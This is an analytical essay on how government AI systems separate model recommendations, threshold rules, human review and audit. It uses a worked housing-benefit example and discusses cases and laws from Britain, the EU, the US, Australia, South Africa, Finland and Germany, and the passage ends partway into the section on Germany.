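# Separating recommendation, policy decision, human oversight and audit in government AI

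## The four roles in a public decision

Public authorities decide who receives a benefit, who waits in jail for trial, who gets a visa and which kitchen an inspector visits next. They now use software in much of this work to score or rank people, flag files, or draft summaries for the official who will decide. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, 2021) defines such a system as one that uses automated reasoning to aid or replace a decision process that people would otherwise carry out. This definition is broad, and it is often hard to tell from outside whether a system is aiding the process or replacing it.

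A decision of this kind has four roles. A system produces a recommendation, which may be a score, ranking, flag, summary or proposed outcome. A policy rule, which somebody set in advance, determines the outcome or default that follows from the recommendation and the facts. A reviewing official can accept, change or reject the proposed outcome in an individual case. An auditor examines the whole system across many cases but does not run it. These roles are harder to tell apart in a working office than in a written description, so it helps to follow a single claim.

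### One claim in a benefits office

A hypothetical office pays housing support to 10,000 households. One claimant is a care worker whose employer pays her every four weeks. Once a year, two paydays fall in the same calendar month, so her income seems to double that month. The office's model compares her file with past claims, scores it 78 out of 100 for likely error, and proposes stopping payment.

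That is the recommendation, which has no consequence by itself. Under the policy rule, any claim that scores 70 or more goes to investigation, and payment continues until an official has decided. Managers chose the threshold of 70 two years ago, weighing costs as well as statistics. It sits in a settings file next to the model's code, where it looks like a technical detail.

An official opens the file. The law allows her to stop payment when a claimant has misreported income but does not require it, so she has discretion, which is the legal freedom to choose between outcomes by weighing the circumstances. If she can see the payslips, she notices the two paydays and continues the payment. That is an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation or the default. If she can see only the number and a line reading "income discrepancy", she may well stop payment, and the care worker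 finds out when the rent is due. Human oversight means review by an official with the power to depart from the output. She has that power in both cases, but only in the first does she have the evidence she needs to use it.

At the end of the year, an auditor from outside the office reinvestigates every claim the model flagged that year and a random sample of those it did not. She then scales up the sample results to represent all the unflagged claims.

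| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (70 or more) | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 9,100 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model flagged 400 correct claims (false positives) and missed 300 faulty ones (false negatives). One in three flagged claims contains a real error, compared with one in twenty across the whole office, so the model does far better than random selection. But two out of three households under investigation had a correct claim. Without the auditor's sample, no one would have known about the 300 missed claims, because officials never open a claim that scores below 70.

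She then turns to the officials, who stopped payment in 450 of the 600 flagged cases, an adherence rate (the share of decisions that match the recommendation) of 75%. Of those 450 claims, 260 were correct. The officials overrode the recommendation in the other 150 cases and were right in 140 of them, so they had good judgement but used it too rarely. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), missing payslips or a daily quota would each explain this. She cannot tell from the table which did, and an official working through one file at a time could not have seen the pattern.

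### Three kinds of program

The score of 78 could have come from a rule-based program or a learned model. In a rule-based program, people write every condition, such as adding 30 points if declared income and the employer's figure differ by more than a fifth. Anyone who can read the code can trace the score. A learned model derives its weights from past cases, and nobody writes the conditions down. It can also pick up faults from those cases. If investigators once looked harder at one group, the training data will contain more proven errors from that group, and the model will tend to score its members higher.

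Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model produces prose, so it could summarise the care worker's file without scoring anything. The summary would have no threshold to dispute, but a missing sentence about paydays would do the same damage as a high score. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 32 uses of generative AI (the wider family that includes language models) at eleven agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

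The kind of program also affects which official controls apply. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs how US federal agencies use AI. Its definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. A program built only from such rules could therefore stop the care worker's payment, for the same reason and on the same day, without being covered by the memorandum.

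### Automation and assistance in a real benefits system

Britain uses a model similar to the invented one. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a learned classifier that assesses the risk of each request before the department pays. Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article for barristers, gives the policy rule that requests scoring above a threshold go to staff. DWP says in its fairness assessment of the model that an employee then reviews all the relevant information and approves or declines the request.

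Lawyers distinguish full automation, in which the recommendation and the rule produce the outcome with no official involved, from assistance, in which an official sees the output and then decides. The British system does both. Requests that the model does not flag go through automatically, and only the flagged ones reach an official. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which summarises a National Audit Office report, describes the department's machine learning as involving no automated decision-making. That is fair for refusals but hard to reconcile with the department's own account of approvals. Treating the two differently is sensible, because a wrong approval costs public money while a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food. But "a human decides" is true of only part of the caseload, just as no official saw 9,400 of the invented claims.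 OMB recognises this problem in its memorandum, which includes cases where a system "silently declines to take an action" among those that can carry risk.

DWP reports that the British model is around three times more effective at identifying high-risk requests than a control sample. That supports using it instead of random checks, but it does not show how many honest people the model flags, which depends on how common fraud is. If one request in twenty were fraudulent, and the model tripled the hit rate, 17 of every 20 flagged requests would still be honest. The department says these people wait a median of one extra day when a human goes on to approve the request. One day is short, but they asked for an advance because they could not wait, and a median does not show how long the slowest cases take.

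### Three degrees of separation

Roles can be separated to three degrees. Separation by step makes them distinct stages, even if one person carries out several of them. For example, a team leader who sets the threshold in January and reviews flagged claims in February has separated the rule from the review only by step. Separation by person gives the roles to different people within one body, and separation by organisation gives them to different bodies.

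The degree of separation can vary within a single system. In Britain, a team inside the department is responsible for the advances model and another employee reviews the flagged requests, which is separation by person. The National Audit Office, a separate organisation, examined the department's machine learning and warned that such models can be biased towards selecting claims from particular groups. Under the American memorandum, OMB requires only separation by person at the checking stage. Someone within the agency who took no part in developing a consequential system must review its impact assessment before the agency deploys it.

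On the recommending side, separation by organisation is common because agencies buy software, a reason that has little to do with checks and balances. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies gave details of development. The supplier, the company or body that builds the system, is then a separate organisation from the start, but this doesn't ensure that anyone can check its work.

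More distance from the model is not always better. An official in another city who receives only the score is well separated from the model but cannot correct it.

### Four tests of a distinct role

A role can have its own job title and still add nothing, so the degree of separation needs to be considered together with four tests of what the role contributes in practice.

Each role needs its own authority. The official handling the care worker's case has that authority if she can continue the payment on her own signature. She has little or no authority if she needs a manager's approval for every override but can accept the recommendation without it. An auditor must be able to obtain the files and report what is in them, but does not need the power to reverse a case.

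Human oversight also needs facts that don't come from the output under review, such as payslips, and enough time to read them before the next case arrives. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

Incentives must not reward an official for agreeing with the AI system's recommendations. Suppose her office counts closed cases and requires a written justification for each override, while agreement takes one click. She then finishes work sooner by agreeing, even though nobody has told her to. A bonus for overrides would be no better, because it would pay her to disagree whether or not the recommendation was wrong.

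Last, the role needs its own record, made at the time, of what the official had in front of her, what she decided and why. If the office stores only the final outcome, an auditor who finds 450 stopped payments cannot tell which of them anyone considered. Records for the other roles should likewise show who approved the threshold of 70 and which version of the model produced the score of 78. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) distinguishes outsiders' need to understand the reasons for a decision from their need to identify the official or institution responsible for it. A decent explanation of the score would meet only the first need, because it would not show whether the supplier, the managers or the official had stopped the care worker's rent.

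### Two variants of the office

Suppose first that the invented office fills all four roles itself, with different staff in each. An analyst maintains the model, a policy manager sets the threshold, caseworkers review, and an internal audit team samples the results. This separation by person can work reasonably well for the caseworkers, who have the files and may have real power to depart from the score. The internal auditors also have good access to information, because they know the databases and can easily ask colleagues questions. But everyone reports to one director. If her budget includes expected savings from stopped payments, the analyst, the manager and the auditors each have a reason to find that the system performs well. Reorganising the staff would not remove that incentive, so the auditors would need protection from outside, such as a duty to publish or a reporting line that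 bypasses the director.

The reviewer in the American memorandum is in much the same position. OMB requires the reviewer's comments to be included in the assessment and to reach whoever accepts the risk, but it does not give the reviewer power to halt deployment. The review also happens before the system goes live, so it is not an audit of decided cases.

In the other variant, the office buys its model and the supplier audits it. The supplier could argue that this meets the definition of audit, since an auditor must not run the system and the office runs it. The tests are harder to meet. The supplier has the best information about the model, because it has the training data and the code. But it fails on incentives, because a bad finding endangers its contract. Its authority and its record are also doubtful if it chooses what to test and keeps the results. It also sees only the system's scores,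 not what officials did with them, so its tables might include the 400 false positives but would omit the 260 wrongly stopped payments.

A supplier's own tests still have value, and an office should want them. An outsider can also learn a good deal without the supplier's secrets. In the 2021 study by three organisations, a "technical audit" is a narrow test of one hypothesis, such as racial bias, using only a system's inputs and outputs. For agencies that cannot see the code, the model or the data, OMB suggests testing before deployment by either querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and receiving the results. The memorandum presents these methods as equivalent, but the agency sees for itself what the model did only when it queries the service.

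### The scale in the United States

The best public count of government AI comes from the US federal inventory, in which agencies list their own uses each year. For 2025 they reported 3,611 uses, of which 445 (12.3%) are labeled "high-impact". Caputo cites both totals from the April 13, 2026 version of OMB's publication. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register rebuilt from OMB's machine-readable file in August, gives the same totals.

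Other published figures agree less well. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 reporting agencies and 105% growth in a year, while Brookings gives 41 agencies and 69% growth. The growth rates differ because Government Executive starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, while the shares Brookings gives for 2024 imply about 2,130. The register also counts 41 agencies, so the Brookings figures look safer. Even 69% overstates how much the technology spread. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the increase came from a change in the agency's reporting rather than a major change in its use.

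A "use" also need not be a running system. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies list projects still in development, pilots, and systems in operation or recently retired. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 under none of those headings. Only 56 of the 3,611 uses fall under benefits processing. But the count omits the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research, and OMB's definition of AI excludes all programs that run purely on hand-written rules.

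The high-impact label matters most here because it triggers the duties to test, review, monitor and offer an appeal. OMB applies it when an output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees that decision. OMB also lists purposes it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding on benefits, detecting fraud in government services and assessing risk for bail. Agencies can rebut the presumption in writing and did so for 110 uses, often on the ground that the output was not a principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge when a system informs a human, and that it would be easier to draw the line at whether AI is part of the process at all. Hiring is also on the list, but FedScoop's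 *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 high-impact uses out of 367, while the Department of Health and Human Services has two out of 447. Differences in their work must explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

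Agencies disclose little about safeguards. Of the 445 high-impact uses, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* finds an established independent review for 37 and an established appeal process for 16, with no answer at all for about seven in ten. A blank does not mean the safeguard is missing, and many of the blanks may break no rule, because OMB requires these answers only for uses in full deployment. More tellingly, Brookings finds that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information. Even a complete entry would leave out much of what the auditor in the invented office needed. OMB's form has fields for the system's outputs, the vendor, operator training and appeals, but none for the rule that turns an output into an outcome or for how often officials depart from it.

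## When a recommendation is already a decision

In the invented housing office, an official could stop the care worker's payment with her signature, and in that sense she decides the case. But she would never have opened the file if the score had been 69, and if the score was all she could see, she had little basis for a decision. People often disagree about such cases because they mean different things by "deciding", and three meanings are in common use.

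Under the formal account, the decision belongs to the person or body with the legal power to make it, which in practice means whoever signs. This gives the claimant someone to appeal against, but an official can sign without considering the claim. Under the causal account, the decision belongs to whatever changes the outcome. The test is whether changing the score, with the facts of the claim held fixed, changes the result. An auditor can approximate this by giving officials old files with altered scores. However, this account also covers a wrong date of birth in a database and the managers' choice of 70 as the threshold, since both change outcomes. Under the deliberative account, the decision belongs to whoever weighed the circumstances. This comes closest to what people want when they ask for a human being to look at their case, but the weighing is hard to observe, and in some systems nobody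 does it.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a city has 2,000 restaurant kitchens and enough inspectors to visit 300 a year. A model ranks the kitchens by risk and the inspectors work down the list. An inspector visits each of the top 300, weighs what she finds and signs a report. Nobody visits or even considers the kitchen ranked 301, though it would have been inspected if the model had ranked it one place higher. This is a decision only under the causal account, which seems right given that the missed visit could affect people who eat there. If the city had enough staff to visit all 2,000 kitchens, the same list would only set the order of the visits.

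A flag that delays payment raises a different problem. Suppose the housing office changes its rule so that a flag suspends payment, and an official reviews the file nine days later and approves it. The formal record shows one decision, in the claimant's favour, although the claimant went nine days without money. This should count as two decisions, because the rule and the flag had already made the payment late before the official decided that it should be made. People in Britain who request an advance of Universal Credit can face a milder version of this, since a flagged request typically takes an extra day.

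When a recommendation takes effect by default, it is harder to tell whether an official made a decision. Suppose a proposed reduction in a claimant's benefit sits in an official's queue and takes effect after 14 days unless she objects. The outcome and the record are the same whether she read the file and agreed or was on leave and nobody considered it. An auditor could find out which is more common by adding plainly wrong proposals to the queue and counting the objections. If the rule leaves it to the claimant to object, there may be no human oversight at all, because the claimant has no power to change the outcome and may not have opened the letter.

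An official who signs 400 files in a day of seven and a half hours has about 67 seconds for each. That may be enough to renew a bus pass from one document, but it is far too little to check a year of payslips, so the number of files alone does not show whether she deliberated. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns of automation bias and adds that people may also follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. He concludes that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. How often officials depart from recommendations is useful evidence of whether they deliberate, although a low rate could also mean that the system is accurate.

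The causal account is best for identifying what settled an outcome, but much worse for identifying who should answer for it, because a tribunal cannot hold a ranking accountable. Legal systems need to identify both, and they differ on when a recommendation counts as a decision.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where a contract requires the decision, where EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, and where the person has given explicit consent. Public agencies will mostly need the second exception.

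The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process. The main ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after a German company that sells credit scores. A woman known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

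The Court held that the score was a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which met the requirement that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the effect on the applicant was significant. The analysis does not depend on the bank employee's role, because the Court treated the decision as made when SCHUFA produced the score.

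The court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the split between the two organisations would have left OQ without a useful explanation. She could have demanded one from the bank, which generally would not know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

On this account, a score counts as a decision only if its causal effect on the outcome is strong enough. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, observes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks did with it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and mere advice at another. At the housing office, the adherence rate was 75%, which is high but not "almost all", so a court might well find that the score did not decide who lost their money. But every score of 70 or more led to an investigation, so the causal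 link to that outcome is complete. Whether an investigation affects someone significantly would depend largely on what happens to their payments during it.

Under the ruling, national law can still authorise such scores, provided that it includes safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The Court's worry about the gap in protection concerned a chain of three parties, so that part of its reasoning applies most directly to agencies that buy scores from a supplier. An agency that builds its own model both makes the decision and holds the explanation for it.

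The European Commission has since proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments published in November 2025. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful and make the contract exception easier to use. It would keep the exception for decisions that the law authorises, so it would change less for public agencies than for companies. The proposal has no effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. In October 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described Article 22 as the provision that restricts such decisions. This suggests that the restriction had survived until then, but it is weak evidence of the exact wording.

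### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has now rewritten this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

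Under Article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A defines a decision as "solely" automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define that phrase, although anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that a given kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. The government, whose departments run many of these systems, can therefore change which decisions these safeguards cover.

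*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, is the fullest guide to the phrase so far. It says the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. She must review every person's case before the organisation applies the decision, so spot checks are not enough. On this reading, approval on the ninth day comes too late for a suspension that began on the first, and an official who never opened her queue was not involved. Whether the 400 signatures count as involvement would depend on what the official who signed looked at in her 67 seconds.

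The draft may still change. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Organisations also seem to apply meaningful involvement inconsistently, according to evidence mentioned in a draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026).

In the same Act, Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. The 14-day default would therefore be automated under the ICO's reading of Article 22A but not under the rule for the intelligence services, because an official on leave still had that opportunity.

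Two features of the general test look odd in public administration. First, the ICO counts approving a benefit as a legal effect, so DWP's automatic approvals of Universal Credit advances would seem to need the safeguards, although somebody who has just received the money has little reason to contest the approval. Second, the draft excludes systems that merely apply a simple rule set by a human, such as a list of accepted payment cards, but many benefit rules are also simple and can still go badly wrong.

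### Pintarich and the missing mental process

In British law, the safeguards that apply depend on human involvement. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court treated human thought as part of what makes something a decision at all. A tax official had entered figures into a template, and a computer had produced a letter that appeared to tell Mr Pintarich that a lump sum would settle his debt, including the interest. He paid the sum, but the tax office later said that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

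Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official had never reached a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with the way agencies now work.

The majority's view is the deliberative account in its purest form. It meant, uncomfortably, that the taxpayer could not hold the agency to its own letter because nobody there had thought about it. If this reasoning were followed consistently, an agency would benefit from thinking less. SCHUFA similarly said that the decisions belonged to its customers, and both organisations gained by denying that they had decided anything. Parliaments can avoid this result by providing that a computer's output counts as the responsible official's decision, which brings back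 the formal account. That account seems the better starting point for deciding who must answer for a decision, even if people disagree about who really made it.

### A duty to ask whether the system works

Under Article 22C, a claimant gets none of the four safeguards if an official took a meaningful part in the decision, even if the score largely determined it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty in English public law, from the *Tameside* case of 1976, applies here. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry on with its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to help. But he had not established whether it could run a reasonable selection without them. Lord Diplock held that a minister must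 ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it.

Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI system needs information about both the system and the case. If the system materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether it is suitable and reliable, and should go further the more the official relies on it. In the housing office, an official who knew that two out of three flagged claims were correct would read a score of 78 very differently from one who thought it meant the claimant was probably cheating.

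She could hardly work that out herself in 67 seconds, or even in a week. But the authority is legally responsible, so its managers could commission one proper test and give the results to every official. Read this way, the duty is quite practical, and it also gives the authority a legal reason to want an audit.

Under *Tameside*, the courts leave the authority to choose its inquiries and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient because the information an authority needs for a rational decision already varies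 with the circumstances. An authority that relies heavily on a recommendation acts irrationally if it ignores the reliability of the system that produced it.

Huq's reply is convincing in the worst cases. If the housing office had bought its model based on a sales brochure, a judge could call that irrational without any new test. The reply is less convincing when the office made a mediocre inquiry. Suppose the managers had read a two-page summary of a trial in another city, with different claimants and no error rates for people whose pay dates vary. That is weak evidence for stopping somebody's rent, but some reasonable authority might have been satisfied with it. The office would then probably win under the existing standard, whereas Craig's closer review would let a court ask whether the inquiry was good enough. Mediocre inquiries are likely to be common, so Craig's argument seems stronger.

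### Automated vetting in South Africa

Millions of applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant have their income checked by a system in which no official weighs the individual case. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 whose income is below R624 a month. The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes how the vetting worked. People could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, compared each applicant with government records on identity, tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checked with the banks, and if the month's deposits came to more than R624, it refused the grant. The check could not distinguish wages from a loan, or from money the applicant was holding for a relative.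 If the bank and the databases disagreed, SASSA relied on the bank check. A rejected applicant could appeal online but could not submit new evidence.

On the formal account SASSA decided these cases, but on the causal account the outcomes came from a sum and a comparison, without anyone deliberating. The bank check is also so simple that a British version might fall under the ICO's exclusion for rules set by a human. That would be strange, because the check can leave a person without money for food.

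Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government in January 2025. He accepted that public money needs protection from fraud, but held that the safeguards must be reasonable and that these kept eligible people out to save money. He struck down the online-only rule, the provisions for database and bank checks, the ban on new evidence in appeals, and the levels of the grant and the income threshold. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable. He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments.

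Twala objected mainly to what the bank check measured, though he also described it as fully automated. An official who added up the same deposits by hand and applied the same rule would have made the same mistakes. Mark Gaffley makes a similar point in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), writing that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. Gaffley works for the Global Center on AI Governance. Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* reports that the Center joined the appeal as a friend of the court. The Center wants the appeal judges to go further than Twala did. Roberts's *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports its lawyer's argument that an automated decision about survival support requires "individualised, intelligible reasons".

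The number of people the vetting wrongly excluded is uncertain. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate that it wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, but the researchers inferred this from the age of the data and job turnover, without reinvestigating rejected claims. When the case went to appeal, counsel put database errors at up to 33% and said that 99% of about a million appeals a month fail. That failure rate is weak evidence about the vetting's accuracy, because an appeal without new evidence mostly repeats the original check.

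Other figures point to a problem before vetting starts. When new regulations made applications online-only in April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million in a month, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes the fall in approvals to the digital process, but the same regulations also tightened the income limit. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so the drop in approvals came almost entirely from people who did not apply, and no score or check had rejected them.

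The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that counsel for SASSA defended automation as the only practical way to handle about 15 million people, and said that human intervention would bring "administrative paralysis". At five minutes a case, checking all 15 million every month would take roughly 7,800 full-time officials. Checking only the 6.5 million or so people on the system who do not receive the grant would take about 3,400. Either would be a heavy burden, though the second may be possible for a grant that reaches 8.5 million people. Counsel for the applicants answered that the order on applications would only add an in-person option for the minority who cannot apply online.

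The government has a stronger point about the checks themselves. Without the bank and database provisions, SASSA would have little more than the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire under the regulations, so the government would have to design a replacement if the judges upheld the whole order. The judges reserved judgment, and Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that they had still not ruled on 25 November and that the government has put its plan for a permanent basic income on hold until they do.

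## The policy rule between a score and an outcome

South Africa's bank check decided whether to refuse an applicant by comparing a month of deposits with R624, a threshold somebody had chosen. Any system that produces a score needs a similar threshold or rule, because the score alone doesn't determine what action to take.

Suppose a model correctly gives a housing claim a 30% chance of containing an error. An official might reasonably write to the claimant and ask for a payslip, since the letter does little harm if the claim is correct. She could hardly justify stopping the rent payments on the same evidence, because she would be wrong seven times out of ten and each mistake would do far more damage. More data on past claims would improve the estimate, but it would not settle how much damage is acceptable or who should bear it.

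### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim contains an error. If the office investigates a correct claim, the loss is c_FP (FP for false positive), which covers staff time and any harm to the claimant. If it leaves a faulty claim alone, the loss is c_FN (FN for false negative), which is mostly public money. In this simple version, a right choice causes no loss.

A claim is correct with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of investigating it is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected cost of leaving it alone is p × c_FN. The office should investigate when the first is smaller:

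(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The fraction on the right is the threshold, and it depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the needless investigation is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8.

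The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the relative harm of the two mistakes from the threshold, which is probably its best use in government. A threshold of t implies that a missed error is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a needless investigation. Managers who choose a threshold set this ratio even if they have never discussed how bad each mistake is, and an auditor can calculate it and ask whether they intended it.

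The threshold also depends on whose costs the office counts. Suppose a needless investigation takes $100 of staff time and a missed error loses $400, which gives a threshold of 0.2. If the investigation also delays the rent and this does $500 of harm to the household, c_FP is $600 and the threshold should be 0.6. An office that looks only at its own budget will leave out the $500 and investigate too many people.

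### Ten thousand claims at two thresholds

Another invented office has 10,000 claims and a model whose probabilities are accurate, so 30% of the claims it rates at 30% do contain an error. The model rates 7,000 claims at 5%, 2,000 at 30% and 1,000 at 85%. The three groups contain 350, 600 and 850 errors, or 1,800 in all.

| Threshold | Claims investigated | Errors found | Innocent claimants troubled | Errors missed |
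|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,000 | 1,450 | 1,550 | 350 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 950 |

Both rows use the same model and claimants. Lowering the threshold adds the 2,000 claims in the middle group, which finds 600 more errors but troubles 1,400 more innocent claimants. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether finding three more errors is worth troubling seven more innocent claimants. A statistician can supply the table but has no special authority to choose the threshold.

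With the costs at $100 and $400, mistakes total $295,000 under the lower threshold and $395,000 under the higher one. Swapping the two costs changes the totals to $655,000 and $155,000. Two managers could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still choose different thresholds.

Real offices rarely have such clean numbers. In the first housing office, only a third of the claims that reached the threshold of 70 contained an error, so the score was not a probability. A manager who read 70 as "70% likely" would have thought she was treating a needless investigation as more than twice as bad as a missed error. If higher scores meant errors were more likely, less than a third of the claims near the threshold contained one, so the office was treating a missed error as at least twice as bad as a needless investigation, the opposite of what she intended.

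Staffing can also set the threshold. An office with enough investigators for 1,000 cases will work through the 85% group and stop there, even if its managers would prefer a different threshold. The finance department then determines the threshold through the staffing budget, perhaps without knowing about the model.

### Finland's written rules

Some legislatures have tried to keep choices of this kind with people who can be held accountable for them. Finland's attempt is the most detailed of those considered here. *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö* (Vainio and Helin, 2023), a briefing by two ministry officials, explains that the tax administration and the national social insurance institution had been automating decisions for years. The country's highest overseers of legality found in 2019 and 2021 that this automation lacked a sufficient legal basis. Parliament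 provided one in February 2023, effective 1 May that year.

*Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*, the text that Finland's parliament adopted, allows an authority to let a system decide a case alone if no part of the case requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Either way, the decision must follow processing rules, which the Act defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to steer the automated processing.

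The authority must document those rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how they avoid discrimination and how the office establishes the facts. The documents must give the approval date and identify the approver, who is responsible for checking that they are lawful. Before the system goes live, the authority makes a formal deployment decision that gives reasons and identifies who made it, and publishes it on its website. For at least five years, the authority must be able to show which rules decided any given case. According to Vainio and Helin, the office always writes the rules in ordinary language first and bases the code on them. A lawyer or a manager can therefore read the policy without reading the program.

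The Act also gives people a free request for correction, which a system cannot decide by itself. An authority can skip this safeguard when it grants what someone asked for and nobody else is affected. This exception avoids the odd result in Britain, where automatic approvals of advances seem to need the same protections as refusals. South Africa's grant applicants would have gained more from the request for correction, since their appeals allowed no new evidence.

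Vainio and Helin say that the test of case-by-case consideration rules out learning AI in practice. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, accordingly says it uses no learning AI in its automated decisions. A threshold on a learned score therefore should not conclude a case by itself. However, the Act covers only the decision that concludes a case, not earlier stages or software that assists an official. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, treats a decision as outside the rules if its system drafts it and an officer then handles it.

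This leaves a large gap for thresholds like the one in the table. A Finnish office that used a learned model to choose which 3,000 claims to investigate would not be concluding any of them, so the Act would not require anyone to document or approve the figure of 0.2. Other Finnish laws, such as those on equality, would still apply. The British advances model would be harder to fit in, because its automatic approvals let a learned model's output help to conclude a case.

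Parliament also weakened one check. Vainio and Helin report that it removed the assessment role that the government's bill had given to the Information Management Board, an independent authority. The remaining separation is mostly between individuals, with named people inside the deciding authority responsible for approval, quality assurance and monitoring. Those who work for public bodies are criminally liable as officials for these tasks, which gives them a strong reason to take the documentation seriously.

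### Section 35a in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the legal conditions are met, for instance whether a candidate is "suitable". Ludwigs and Velling trace the section to a law modernising tax procedure and date it to 1 January 2017.

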